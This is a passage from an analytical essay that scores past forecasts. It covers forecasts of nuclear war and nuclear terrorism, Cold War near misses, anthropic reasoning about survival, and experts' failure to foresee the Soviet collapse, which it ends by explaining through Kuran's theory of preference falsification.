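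The case that prevention worked is stronger in the former Soviet Union. In December 1991 Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, warned that even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of their nuclear weapons, they could lose as many as 250. Congress paid for the programme that Lugar had devised with Senator Sam Nunn, which helped to bring weapons back to Russia or destroy them. Twenty-five years later, nobody had found a loose one. The danger was specific and officials could count the weapons, but we can't say how many would have gone missing without the programme.

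A forecaster can guard against this problem by giving two probabilities in advance, one for a world with no new policy and one for a world with a named list of measures. Allison partly did this when he said that an attack was more likely than not on the current path, and that his full agenda would cut the risk to nearly zero. But he gave no figure for partial adoption of the agenda, and governments then carried out only part of it.

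### Ukraine

Nine days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Metaculus asked 13 of its most accurate forecasters how likely eight nuclear events were by the end of 2022. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (Metaculus, 2022) reports their median answers on 24 March. They gave a 0.35% chance to a full-scale exchange, in which the United States and Russia would each launch at least 100 warheads, and a 2% chance to a Russian nuclear weapon killing anyone outside Russia. They put a detonation in Ukraine at 1% or less, and the site did not accept answers below 1% on that question. They gave an 11% chance to a Russian detonation of any kind, including a test.

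None of the eight events happened within the forecast period. The forecasters thought the most likely was Russia placing nuclear weapons in Belarus, which they gave a 35% chance. Vladimir Putin announced that plan in March 2023 and said in June that the first warheads had arrived. The forecast counts as a miss, with a Brier score of 0.12, although the forecasters had identified a real possibility and were about six months early.

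That month Samotsvety, another group of successful forecasters, estimated the chance that someone who stayed in London would die in a nuclear attack within a month. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear specialist who had worked on arms control for the US Senate, criticised their reasoning and reluctantly gave his own estimates.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia kills someone within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
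| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
| If so, an informed resident has failed to get out | 25% | 70% |
| If so, share of people in central London who die | 78% | 78% |
| Chance of dying by staying | 0.0024% | 0.037% |

The totals differ by a factor of fifteen, but the two sides nearly agreed on the chance of an exchange and disagreed most about what would follow. Strategists have argued since the start of the Cold War about whether anyone could stop a nuclear war from escalating, and Scoblic objected that assigning an 18% chance to a strike on London meant taking a confident position on an open question. The forecasters replied that uncertainty need not mean 50%, since if we know nothing about four possible outcomes, each should get 25%. Scoblic answered that the result then depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. That seems right to me only as an objection to starting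 from ignorance, and both sides also had arguments about how leaders would behave.

Samotsvety had put the chance of a nuclear exchange within a year at 0.8%, and Scoblic had put it at 1.25%. No exchange followed, but this does almost nothing to settle the dispute because both forecasts earn nearly perfect scores. Scoblic also quoted James Acton, a physicist who studies nuclear escalation and believes in probabilistic forecasting, as saying of nuclear use, "I can't even estimate the order of magnitude."

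The group's average similarly hid wide disagreement. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that the eight members' estimates of the risk of death in London ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a difference of nearly seven orders of magnitude.

The journalist Bob Woodward reported that in autumn 2022 US intelligence saw a 50% chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Russia withdrew from the city that November before any encirclement, so the estimate was never tested. It apparently prompted a US diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow against nuclear use. The absence of a nuclear strike therefore doesn't show that the alarm was false, because the warnings may have helped prevent one.

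### Disagreement step by step

To find out why estimates differ so much, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment held three workshops in 2024 on crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Thirty-six people, including nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters, completed the exercise. Each workshop considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, all beginning with twenty-five deaths. Participants estimated the chance of escalation through five further steps: a hundred more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, its use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear strike on a US state.

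In one of the China scenarios, participants' estimates of the chance of all-out war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, all-out war would come after eleven seconds on average by one participant's estimates, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. Much of this spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of each step in the escalation. A 10% chance at each of five steps gives one in 100,000, while a 1% chance at each gives one in ten billion. The researchers doubted that differences among the very smallest estimates were meaningful.

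Participants were also more confident about how a war would escalate than they admitted in discussion. There were sixteen possible routes to all-out war, and on average participants gave the one they thought most likely a 70 to 75% chance of being the route such a war would follow. Yet in every scenario they picked at least five different routes as the most likely. Their professional background was unrelated to how likely they thought escalation was. Because the scenarios are imaginary, the results can't show how accurate these judgements were, but the disagreement is a good reason to distrust a single confident figure for the risk in a crisis.

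### Forecasts still open

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the largest survey of experts on nuclear risk, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, while a sample of the American public gave 10%. Over about twenty years, the experts' forecast implies a yearly risk of roughly 0.25% and the superforecasters' 0.05%. Both are far below the 3.4% from Lugar's survey, but a single terrorist bomb would have counted in that survey and almost certainly would not kill enough people to count in this one. Experts surveyed in 1997 gave a median 29% chance of any use of nuclear weapons in combat within fifty years.

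If no catastrophe happens by 2045, the experts will score 0.0025 and the superforecasters 0.0001, but this will be little evidence of which group understood the risk better. Some questions that resolve sooner may help. The median expert saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and the same chance that Iran would acquire nuclear weapons by then. The invasion would roughly double the risk of catastrophe, and Iran acquiring nuclear weapons would raise it by half.

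Williams and colleagues also asked experts for the kind of conditional forecast that Allison left out. The median expert thought a secure crisis communications network linking all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25%, and six named policies together would halve it. If governments adopt all six and no catastrophe occurs by 2045, the experts could claim at most that the policies cut the risk from about 5% to 2.5%, not that they averted a likely catastrophe.

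The public remains much more worried. YouGov polled 1,148 Americans between 30 October and 2 November 2025, and 46% thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, while 37% thought it unlikely. In the same poll, 44% expected terrorists or criminals to use a nuclear weapon in the country in that time. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to expect a nuclear war (57% to 37%) and far less likely to trust Donald Trump with decisions about nuclear weapons, so some answers probably reflect opinions of the president.

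Similar polls have produced very different results. The share of respondents calling such a war likely was 34% four days after the invasion of Ukraine and 67% in February 2024, according to figures that Williams and colleagues collected from YouGov and the data company Statista. It is hard to see what could have doubled the ten-year risk between those dates, and differences in survey methods may explain part of the change. The period covered by the 2025 responses runs until late 2035.

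## Does the absence of nuclear war show that the forecasts were wrong?

In 1960, Snow called nuclear explosions within ten years a certainty, and he had turned out to be wrong by the end of 1970. A forecast of a 1% annual risk of nuclear war is much harder to prove wrong, because a world with that risk would go eighty-one years without a nuclear war nearly half the time.

If the yearly risk of nuclear war is a constant p, the chance of 81 years without one is (1 − p)^81. We can use this to compare forecasts with Bayes' rule, which revises the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicted the evidence. Suppose that just after Nagasaki someone thought the yearly risk was equally likely to be 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%. To update today, she multiplies the 25% probability she gave each rate by the chance of 81 years without nuclear war at that rate, then scales the four results so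 that they add up to 100%.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44% | 25% | 68% |
| 2% | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 25% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 25% | 0.03% |

Her average estimate of the yearly risk falls from 4.5% to 1.4%. The record almost rules out a yearly risk of 10% and is strong evidence against 5%, but it is little evidence against the RAND panel's figure of about 1%.

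The 1.4% depends heavily on the four yearly risks she started with. A yearly risk of 0.1% would produce the same record of no nuclear war 92% of the time. If she had included it as a fifth option, with the same starting probability as the others, it would now have a probability of 59%, and her average would be 0.6%. The starting date matters too, since counting from the day after Nagasaki leaves out the only nuclear war. Including 1945 gives one year with nuclear war in 82, or 1.2%, though only one country had the bomb then.

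Assuming a constant risk is less of a problem than it may seem, because the absence of nuclear war is evidence about the total risk, however much of it fell in crises. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) reports that, during the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy thought the chance that the Soviets would go to war was between one in three and even. An even chance of nuclear war in those thirteen days would lower the chance of avoiding war as much as 69 years at 1% a year. Yet if there had been no danger at any other time, the average risk since 1945 would be only 0.85% a year. One can therefore believe both that the chance of nuclear war in the 1962 crisis was even and that the long-run risk is below 1% a year.

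Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the chance at no more than one in a hundred 26 years later. The peaceful outcome favours Bundy's figure over Kennedy's by two to one at most, so it can't show which of them was right.

### Near misses

Scouras argues that during the Cold War, accidents, false alarms and misunderstandings were probably more likely to lead to nuclear use than a deliberate decision to attack. Several such incidents are on record, and we should learn more from them than from the absence of war alone. But each incident involved both a failure and something that stopped it from leading to nuclear use, and people disagree about which deserves more weight.

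During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships were dropping depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface when its captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Soviet procedure required three senior officers to agree before firing it. One of them, Vasili Arkhipov, is said to have persuaded Savitsky to surface and wait for orders from Moscow.

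The witnesses don't agree on what happened. Vadim Orlov, who served on board, recalled an order to prepare the torpedo, but the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, calls that part of his account controversial. In another version, the submarine was already on the surface when Savitsky, thinking the Americans were attacking, called for an urgent dive and the torpedo. A signalling officer was blocking the stairway, and during the brief delay Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and deliberately firing to one side. Arkhipov described the night at a conference in 1997, and the National Security Archive takes his talk as implicit confirmation that the captain could have used the weapon.

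The man on the stairs blocked Savitsky's way by pure luck. If Savitsky had got below, the three-officer rule would still have applied as a safeguard. But its effect depended on the officers involved, and nobody knows what another officer would have done in Arkhipov's place.

The public found the crisis reassuring. In April 1963 only 5% of Americans expected a world war within a year, the lowest figure of the 1950s and 1960s, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith 2003). Perhaps they were right that both governments had learned caution. But the public didn't know about the submarine, and neither did Kennedy or Bundy when they made their estimates.

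On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles, which left Moscow at most 25 minutes to respond. Stanislav Petrov, the watch officer often described as the man who saved the world, decided at once that the alarm was false. The historian Simon Miles doubts that the world was so close to nuclear war. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he points out that the General Staff accepted Petrov's verdict straight away, which commanders living in fear of a surprise attack would hardly have done. This suggests that the outcome depended less on Petrov alone, but we still don't know how the General Staff would have reacted if a more credulous officer had reported the attack as real.

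The American warning system had a cross-check against false alarms. In June 1980 a computer fault put non-existent Soviet missiles on some of its screens. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) explains that duty officers at the lower-level centres had two sets of displays. One showed data directly from some of the satellites and radars, and the other showed the central air defence command's analysis of all the data. Any sign of a threat prompted a conference call among the four centres. A fault in one computer was therefore unlikely to fool everyone, although a fault in the sensors themselves might have been harder to catch.

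Historians argue most about Able Archer, a NATO exercise in early November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet forces put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, gave his handlers documents showing that Soviet officials saw the exercise as a prelude to an attack. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) calls it a near miss. A 1990 review for the US president concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger". Documents released in 2021 suggest that a Soviet air commander had ordered preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

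Miles thinks the war scare is a myth. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to simulated nuclear strikes, which is when a disguised attack would have come. East German intelligence knew the exercise's script in advance. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, met twice later that month and discussed mostly domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, who was a member, said the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention.

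Fraise and colleagues (2023), in *Able Archer*, find no good evidence that Soviet leaders were about to strike first, but they think it is too early to rule out a risk of escalation. Some Politburo records remain closed, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was in hospital at the time. The surviving files are also a biased sample, because East German intelligence shredded many of its papers in 1989 but spared those that showed its agents as competent or as peacemakers. Miles has much the better evidence on the Kremlin's intentions. It is less clear what a nervous commander in Poland might have done if the Americans had matched the Soviet alert, which they chose not to do.

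The last of the famous cases came after the Cold War, on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile fired from a submarine. Norway had told Moscow about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the device for authorising a strike, for the first time. The Russians soon saw that the rocket was not heading for them. Sceptics doubt that anyone in Moscow seriously took it for an attack, since a single missile would have been an odd way to start a war at a time of good relations. Even so, the failure to pass on Norway's message could have mattered more if relations had been worse.

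If each of four incidents (Cuba, the September alarm, Able Archer and the rocket) had an even chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of escaping all four was about 6%. At 10% each it was 66%, and at 1% each it was 96%. The absence of war is therefore evidence against even odds each time, but it can't show whether the incidents were fairly dangerous or nearly harmless. The fact that the safeguards held every time is also weak evidence that they were reliable, since a safeguard that fails one time in five would still hold four times in a row 41% of the time.

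Knowing about more incidents would help, but they can take decades to come to light. The story of Savitsky's order emerged only in 2002. The people who describe these incidents also often have reputations to protect or improve.

### Looking back from a history that people survived

If a nuclear war in 1962 had killed everyone, nobody would be scoring forecasts now. Anyone who looks back will therefore find that no such war happened, however likely it was. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the way we get the evidence limits what it could have shown. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) applied the same reasoning to cosmic disasters in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, arguing that observers can only find that their own species has survived so far.

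Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, turned the idea into a formula. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Among histories that still contain people, the share in which the catastrophe happened is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in each period and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Survivors will find an eruption in only about 9% of past periods (0.05 / 0.55), so the true risk is 5.5 times the rate in their records. As the chance of survival approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we can't reliably infer from history how often events that would certainly kill everyone occur. They call the range of possible disasters hidden in this way the anthropic shadow.

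If this argument were right, the table of survival chances above would be worthless for any war that nobody could survive. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that it is wrong. He accepts that survivors in a dangerous world see unusually few disasters. But dangerous worlds seldom have survivors, so being alive is evidence that the world is not very dangerous. He shows that the two effects cancel out.

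In the volcano example, suppose the survivors find one eruption in eleven periods, and the true risk per period is either 1/2 or 1/11. Given that they survived, seeing only one eruption favours the higher risk by about 4 to 1, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues had in mind. But a world with the lower risk is about 280 times as likely to survive all eleven periods. Together, these two facts favour the lower risk by about 72 to 1, the same ratio we would get by treating each period as a toss of a biased coin.

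Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth from a safe distance. She would still be alive to discover it if everyone on Earth had died, so her evidence has no survivorship bias, and she should treat Earth's long survival as a sign of low risk. A human with the same records knows everything relevant that she knows, so it would be odd if he had to reach a different answer merely because he lives on Earth.

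Two essays conclude that survival is evidence of lower risk. *Against Anthropic Shadow* replaces extinction with a harmless event that sometimes turns the sky permanently from blue to green. People under a blue sky could surely treat its colour as evidence about how often the event occurs. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* works through a nuclear example. Someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the Cold War was very dangerous, with a 1% chance of avoiding extinction, or fairly safe, with a 90% chance. After surviving it, she should assign only a 1.1% probability to the dangerous version.

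Thomas expects one step of his argument to remain controversial, namely that we should match our beliefs to known chances without first asking what we would believe if we didn't know who or where we were. Some philosophers start with that question, and their answers can depend on how many people each possible world contains. Thomas's argument still seems stronger, because otherwise we would need a theory of our own existence before we could estimate the bias of a coin.

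The outcome of this argument makes little difference for nuclear war. Scouras says there is no credible scenario in which nobody survives to repopulate the Earth, even though a large war could kill billions. If humanity is certain to survive, then Q, the probability of survival, is 1 and the formula of Ćirković and colleagues gives no bias. A more cautious reader could take Q to be the share of people left alive to look back. The correction then cannot exceed a factor of 1/Q, so for a war that killed half of humanity it would at most double the estimated risk, for example from 1% to 2%.

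A terrorist bomb that destroyed one city, or a few weapons fired by one side in a regional war, would have left nearly everyone alive to know about it. The absence of any such attack since 1945 is therefore ordinary evidence of how likely such attacks were. It is also evidence about larger wars, to the extent that they would begin with a few weapons and then escalate.

### Certain, more likely than not, a few per cent a year

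Forecasters who said that nuclear war was certain by a date that has passed were wrong, even allowing for near misses and observation selection. Near misses can show that the world was lucky to avoid war, but if war had been certain, luck could not have prevented it.

The absence of nuclear war counts only mildly against a single forecast that it was "more likely than not within ten years", but strongly against the same forecast made repeatedly. If the chance of war had been 51% in each of the eight decades since 1945, the chance of avoiding it in all eight would have been about one in 300. Allison's argument from prevention could excuse one or two misses at most. No one person made all eight forecasts, so this is evidence against habitually predicting war, and much weaker evidence about whether the Americans polled in 1983 misjudged their own unusually tense decade.

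Whether the record fits a risk of "a few per cent a year" depends on the exact figure. An average of 2% a year over the whole nuclear age is quite compatible with it. At 3%, the chance of going this long without nuclear war drops to 8%, and at 4% to under 4%. Forecasts of nuclear terrorism have been tested over a shorter period. The 3.4% a year implied by Lugar's experts gives a 48% chance of no attack in the twenty-one years since the survey, so the record doesn't rule out their estimate. Nor does it rule out the physicist David Albright's estimate of 1% over ten years, which makes the absence of an attack about twice as likely.

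We won't be able to tell the low estimates apart any time soon. It would take another 250 years without nuclear war for the record to be twenty times as likely under a yearly risk of 0.1% as under one of 1%.

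## Who predicted the end of the Soviet Union, and why did most experts miss it?

Experts on the Soviet Union expected the state to last, and their mistake is the largest false negative since 1945. Most people who predicted nuclear war made the opposite mistake, expecting something that never came. The Soviet Union broke up less than seven years after Mikhail Gorbachev became its leader in March 1985. Gorbachev tried to revive a stagnant economy with reforms called perestroika, and later allowed much freer speech. In 1989 the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell one after another. Hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power in August 1991 but failed within days, and by the end of December all fifteen Soviet republics had become independent.

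### What the specialists expected

Lipset and Bence (1994), in *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism*, reviewed what Western specialists had written about the Soviet future. They report that in 1987 virtually all of these specialists expected Gorbachev's reforms to stay within the communist system and disagreed only about how much he could change. The optimists included Archie Brown, a leading British specialist, whose hopes included elections with a choice of candidates, weaker ministries and more use of markets. William Odom, a senior Soviet analyst in the US Army, thought Gorbachev wanted only to revive the old system.

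Odom wrote that if Gorbachev did want fundamental change, the chances that he could control it were "small, virtually nil". He was right about that, but he then reasoned that because the danger was so plain, Gorbachev must have a more limited aim. He assumed that Gorbachev understood as well as he did how brittle the system was. Gorbachev later wrote that he and his colleagues "did not realize immediately" how far they would have to go.

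Other specialists gave dates. Jerry Hough of Duke University wrote in 1988 that it was "wildly optimistic" to think the system would shatter in the next five to ten years. In 1990 he was sure that Gorbachev would stay in power until at least 1995, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books reviewing his forecasts. Gorbachev resigned in December 1991. If "sure" means 100%, the 1990 forecast gets the worst possible Brier score. Hough deserves some credit for identifying Gorbachev in 1980 as one of a few younger officials likely to bring great changes, when some of his colleagues thought the next generation would be much like the last.

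By 1990 specialists no longer agreed, and a few saw the end coming, though only about a year ahead. Seweryn Bialer wrote that year that the Soviet order was probably passing a point of no return, and Martin Malia wrote that the country was no longer a superpower. Hough attacked them both.

Many experts assumed the Soviet Union was stable, and Lipset and Bence put much of the blame on politics. The right saw a ruthless state that controlled the police, the press and the schools, and could not imagine anyone overthrowing it from inside. Much of the left saw a distorted form of socialism that might still improve. Their agreement that the Soviet Union would last probably looked more reliable than it was because they disagreed about nearly everything else.

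Academic theories of the Soviet Union didn't help experts foresee its collapse. From the 1950s to the 1970s most scholars used the totalitarian model, in which a single centre of command controls every organisation in society, and this made it hard to see how change could start. In the pluralist model, which largely replaced it in the 1970s, the Soviet government mediated among interest groups, and scholars who used this model tended not to see why the system needed replacing. Both groups also wanted to explain how the Soviet Union worked, so they looked for whatever held it together and took its survival for granted. Journalists and politicians who disliked the Soviet Union had more reason to look for its weaknesses.

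Lipset and Bence support their account with quotations rather than a count of expert predictions, and they chose the quotations knowing that the Soviet Union had collapsed. Still, experts who were surprised by the collapse are easy to find.

### Six essays out of fourteen

Specialists had discussed collapse long before Gorbachev. In 1969 the political scientist Zbigniew Brzezinski, later President Carter's national security adviser, edited a book of fourteen essays on the Soviet future. Six contributors, including Brzezinski and the historian Robert Conquest, considered collapse "as a serious possibility although not immediately". Conquest wrote that the political system was so badly suited to the country's society and economy that change might be "sudden and catastrophic".

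The phrase about a serious possibility comes from a 1993 article in which Odom summarised six different earlier essays. It is as vague as the CIA's "serious possibility" of 1951, so we can't score it. Still, "possible, but not soon" was a good description of a state that would last another twenty-two years.

Four of the six were not academics, while six of the other eight were. Lipset and Bence take this as a sign that scholars were worse at imagining the Soviet Union's end. They may be right, but with so few people, chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided about one time in six if profession made no difference. Brzezinski also chose the contributors, so six out of fourteen is weak evidence of opinion in the field as a whole.

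### Scoring the prophets

People said to have foreseen the collapse usually get credit only for predicting that it would happen. Such a forecast also includes claims about at least when the state will fall and what will bring it down. None of the people in the table gave a probability, so the verdicts on their forecasts are judgements.

| Forecaster | Outcome | Date | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
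| Andrei Amalrik, Soviet dissident, 1969 | Right | By 1985, six years too early | War with China: wrong |
| Emmanuel Todd, French demographer, 1976 | Right | No single year | Social decay, then botched reform: largely right |
| Bernard Levin, British journalist, 1977 | Partly right | Declined to guess | Reformers rising inside the party: partly right |
| Hélène Carrère d'Encausse, French historian, 1978 | Right | No single year | Conflict among nationalities: right, but mostly the wrong ones |
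| Daniel Patrick Moynihan, US senator, 1979–80 | Right | The 1980s, nearly right | Economy, health and nationalities: largely right |
| Randall Collins, American sociologist, 1980 | Right | Before 2001, right but broad | Overextension abroad: partly right |

Amalrik is the most famous of them because he put a date in his title, *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* He argued that the regime was growing weaker, that educated people wanted the rule of law, and that workers would turn violent if their living standards stopped rising. Any serious shock would then bring the state down, and its non-Russian nations would break away. He expected that shock to be a war with China beginning between 1975 and 1980, but the war never came. In 1984 KGB officers visited the dissident Natan Sharansky in prison and laughed about the prediction, telling him that Amalrik was long dead and they were still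 there. The Soviet Union collapsed seven years later. Amalrik was badly wrong about the timing and the cause, but largely right about the weaknesses.

Todd, who would later forecast the decline of American power, saw in statistics that Soviet infant mortality was rising and that the economy was falling behind those of the country's Eastern European satellites. He expected clumsy reforms to lead the non-Russian republics to secede, which is close to what happened. The evidence was available in Soviet sources, which the American demographer Murray Feshbach used in the 1970s and 1980s to show that more infants were dying and adults were living shorter lives. Lipset and Bence say no other industrialised country outside the communist world had both trends. Meanwhile, most specialists and the CIA accepted an estimate that Soviet output was about 60% of America's, which was far too high.

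Carrère d'Encausse also used population figures. Birth rates were low among Russians and high among the Muslims of Central Asia, who had little share in running the country. She thought this difference would fatally strain the state. The first big ethnic riots under Gorbachev did break out in Kazakhstan, in December 1986. But the Baltic republics led the push for independence, and the Central Asian republics were among the last to leave the union.

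Levin's article in *The Times* was strikingly accurate in places. He predicted that the leaders of the change would be model officials already working in regional government, and that there would be no barricades or burning offices. Gorbachev was running the Stavropol region at the time. Levin also mentioned 14 July 1989, but only "for neatness' sake", because it would be the bicentenary of the storming of the Bastille. He shouldn't get credit for the date, since he had just said that guessing it was neither possible nor useful. He also imagined secret opponents of the system waiting for their moment, whereas Gorbachev wanted to save it.

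Moynihan told the Senate in January 1980 that "the breakup of the Soviet Empire" could turn out to be the main event of the 1980s. This came true weeks before the decade ended if he meant the satellites in Eastern Europe, but he was two years early if he meant the Soviet Union itself. His reasons (a stalled economy, rising death rates and tension among the nationalities) hold up well either way.

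Collins argued on geopolitical grounds that the Soviet Union had taken on more military and political commitments than it could sustain, and that "extensive decline" was very likely before the twenty-first century. He expected Moscow to lose the Baltic, Ukraine, the Caucasus and Central Asia once central power broke down. Hall (1998), in *On collapse of USSR*, explains that on Collins's theory, losing a foreign war makes an overextended government look illegitimate, and that only a stronger economy had saved the United States from a similar fate after Vietnam. The Soviet Union did lose a war in Afghanistan, and withdrew in 1989. But the theory doesn't account for a leader loosening his own party's grip, which did more damage than the war. Collins had trouble getting the paper published, and Hall recalls that Sovietologists thought he was "nuts". Of the six, Collins has the best claim to have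 been right by a stated date, although his deadline was twenty years away and much easier to meet than Amalrik's.

The list leaves out failed predictions of Soviet collapse. In 1941 the US War Department told President Roosevelt that Germany would conquer the Soviet Union within one to three months. Michel Garder, a French author, published a book in 1965 that predicted collapse in 1970, and a Yale professor dismissed it as "the latest in a long line of apocalyptic predictions". People had indeed been predicting the end of Soviet communism since it began. Some of the successful predictions were not impressive either. Sun Myung Moon, founder of the Unification Church, told followers in 1972 that communism would be "altogether ruined" in its seventieth year, which was 1987. He missed by four years, which was closer than the dissident Amalrik, who missed by six.

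### Brzezinski's five options

Brzezinski published another book on the subject in early 1989, a few months before the Berlin Wall opened. He described five possible futures for the Soviet Union: successful perestroika, prolonged and inconclusive turmoil, a return to stagnation, a coup by hardliners, and fragmentation. He thought turmoil was the most likely for the next several years, and called fragmentation a "much more remote possibility" than stagnation.

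Three of the five outcomes Brzezinski listed occurred within three years, as turmoil led to a coup and the failed coup led to fragmentation. But a list that covers nearly everything can't be wrong unless its author says how likely each outcome is, and Brzezinski ranked the actual ending low. He gave only one number, a chance of a little over 50% that some form of communism would still exist in the Soviet Union in 2017. That forecast has a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%.

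Lipset and Bence judge him more kindly, because he was certain, correctly, that perestroika would fail. Depending on which quotation one picks, he could be counted among those who predicted the Soviet collapse or those who missed it. By his own later account, he argued in a 1950 master's thesis that the Soviet Union would break up along national lines. In 1969 he took the possibility of collapse seriously. In 1976 he wrote that social change would take at least several generations to make much difference to Soviet politics.

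### Did the CIA fail?

Critics on both left and right accused the CIA of failing to foresee the Soviet collapse. Moynihan, who wanted to abolish the agency, said it had failed in its "single, overriding defining mission" of charting Soviet affairs. Stansfield Turner, a former director, wrote in 1991 of "the enormity of this failure". Critics could also point to Robert Gates, the agency's head of analysis, who told senators in March 1986 that he saw no hint of fundamental change in the Soviet Union and could not spare the resources for "idly speculating" about a different one.

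The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* is the fullest reply. It treats predicting the collapse like predicting a military attack, with three parts: the strategic problem of seeing the long decline, the tactical problem as the crisis approaches, and the final problem of giving warning when the event is close.

The agency can reasonably claim to have identified the long decline in Soviet growth, though analysts overestimated the size of the economy. An official estimate from 1985, Gorbachev's first year, showed annual growth falling from 5.3% in the late 1960s to 2.6% in the late 1970s and 1.6% in 1979–82. It attributed the decline to a shortage of new workers, more expensive raw materials and rigid planning. But the same estimate reported a recovery to 2.3% in 1980–84, forecast 2.5 to 3% for 1985, and left open whether that would last. Slow growth alone could not have shown that the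 state was in danger, since many countries grow at 2 or 3% a year without collapsing.

The agency's defence is stronger for the Soviet Union's last years. Its supporters say that from 1989 its Office of Soviet Analysis warned that Gorbachev might lose control, and was more pessimistic about him than any other part of the US intelligence community. Later warnings covered the break-up of the union. After the coup of August 1991, the chairmen of both congressional oversight committees rejected the claim that nobody had alerted the government.

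If the warnings were that plain, the CIA did not miss the collapse altogether. But they came only two years before it, so the complaint about 1986, when Gates thought the question wasn't worth studying, still stands. Warning that Gorbachev might lose power was also not quite the same as warning that the Soviet Union might collapse, because his successor could have held the country together by force, as the plotters of August 1991 meant to do.

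### Hidden opinions

Perhaps nobody could have done much better. In April 1989, before any of that year's revolutions, the economist Timur Kuran published *Sparks and prairie fires*, a theory of why revolutions take people by surprise (Kuran 1989). It started from France in 1789, Russia in February 1917 and Iran in 1978–79. Lenin, speaking in Switzerland early in 1917, said that his generation would not live to see the revolution. Sixteen months before the Shah fled Iran, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who would soon replace the Shah, told close associates that the Shah would suppress the unrest. Even revolutionaries were surprised, so better spying alone would not make revolutions predictable.

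Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, which means hiding what one really wants. People who dislike their government keep quiet while the opposition looks weak. Each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public against the discomfort of pretending. Let x be someone's private view, from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly for the opposition), and let S be the share of people she expects to support the opposition. She sides with the opposition in public when

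F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here F is the social reward for backing the opposition and f is the reward for backing the government. Each grows with that side's support. N is the satisfaction of being honest. As S rises, the left-hand side grows and the right-hand side shrinks, so each person has a threshold, the amount of visible opposition at which she starts backing the opposition. The calculation omits her own effect on the outcome because it is too small to matter.

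Two hypothetical towns have ten people each. Each person's threshold is the number of others who must already be protesting before he or she will join.

| | Thresholds | Average | Protesting now | If one person who needs 3 (A) or 5 (B) needs one fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 2 | 10 |
| Town B | 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 4.6 | 3 | 3 |

In town A the first person protests alone, and the second joins because one person is already out. The next two people each need to see three protesters, so the protest stops at two. Suppose a rumour or a bad winter makes one of the people waiting for three slightly braver, so that she needs only two. This lowers the town's average threshold from 4.6 to 4.5. She joins, which makes three, and then the other joins, which makes four. That is enough for the person with a threshold of four, and so on until all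 ten are in the street.

Town B has the same average and more visible dissent, but its government is much safer. Three people are protesting, and each of the others will join only if at least five already are. If any one of the ten needed one fewer protester before joining, nothing would change. An observer who counted protesters or measured average discontent would worry about the wrong town. The teaching slides *Tipping Points* give a more extreme example, a classroom where every student is waiting for one other person to rebel, so nobody does, however angry they all are.

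The example also suggests why revolutions look inevitable afterwards. Once all ten people in town A have come out, everyone can see how much discontent there was, and historians can write about ten grievances when they would have found only two the day before.

In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe. In early 1990, he had a German polling institute ask East Germans whether they had expected such a peaceful revolution a year earlier. Only 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said they had been completely surprised. People tend to think afterwards that they saw events coming, so the share who had been surprised was probably even higher.

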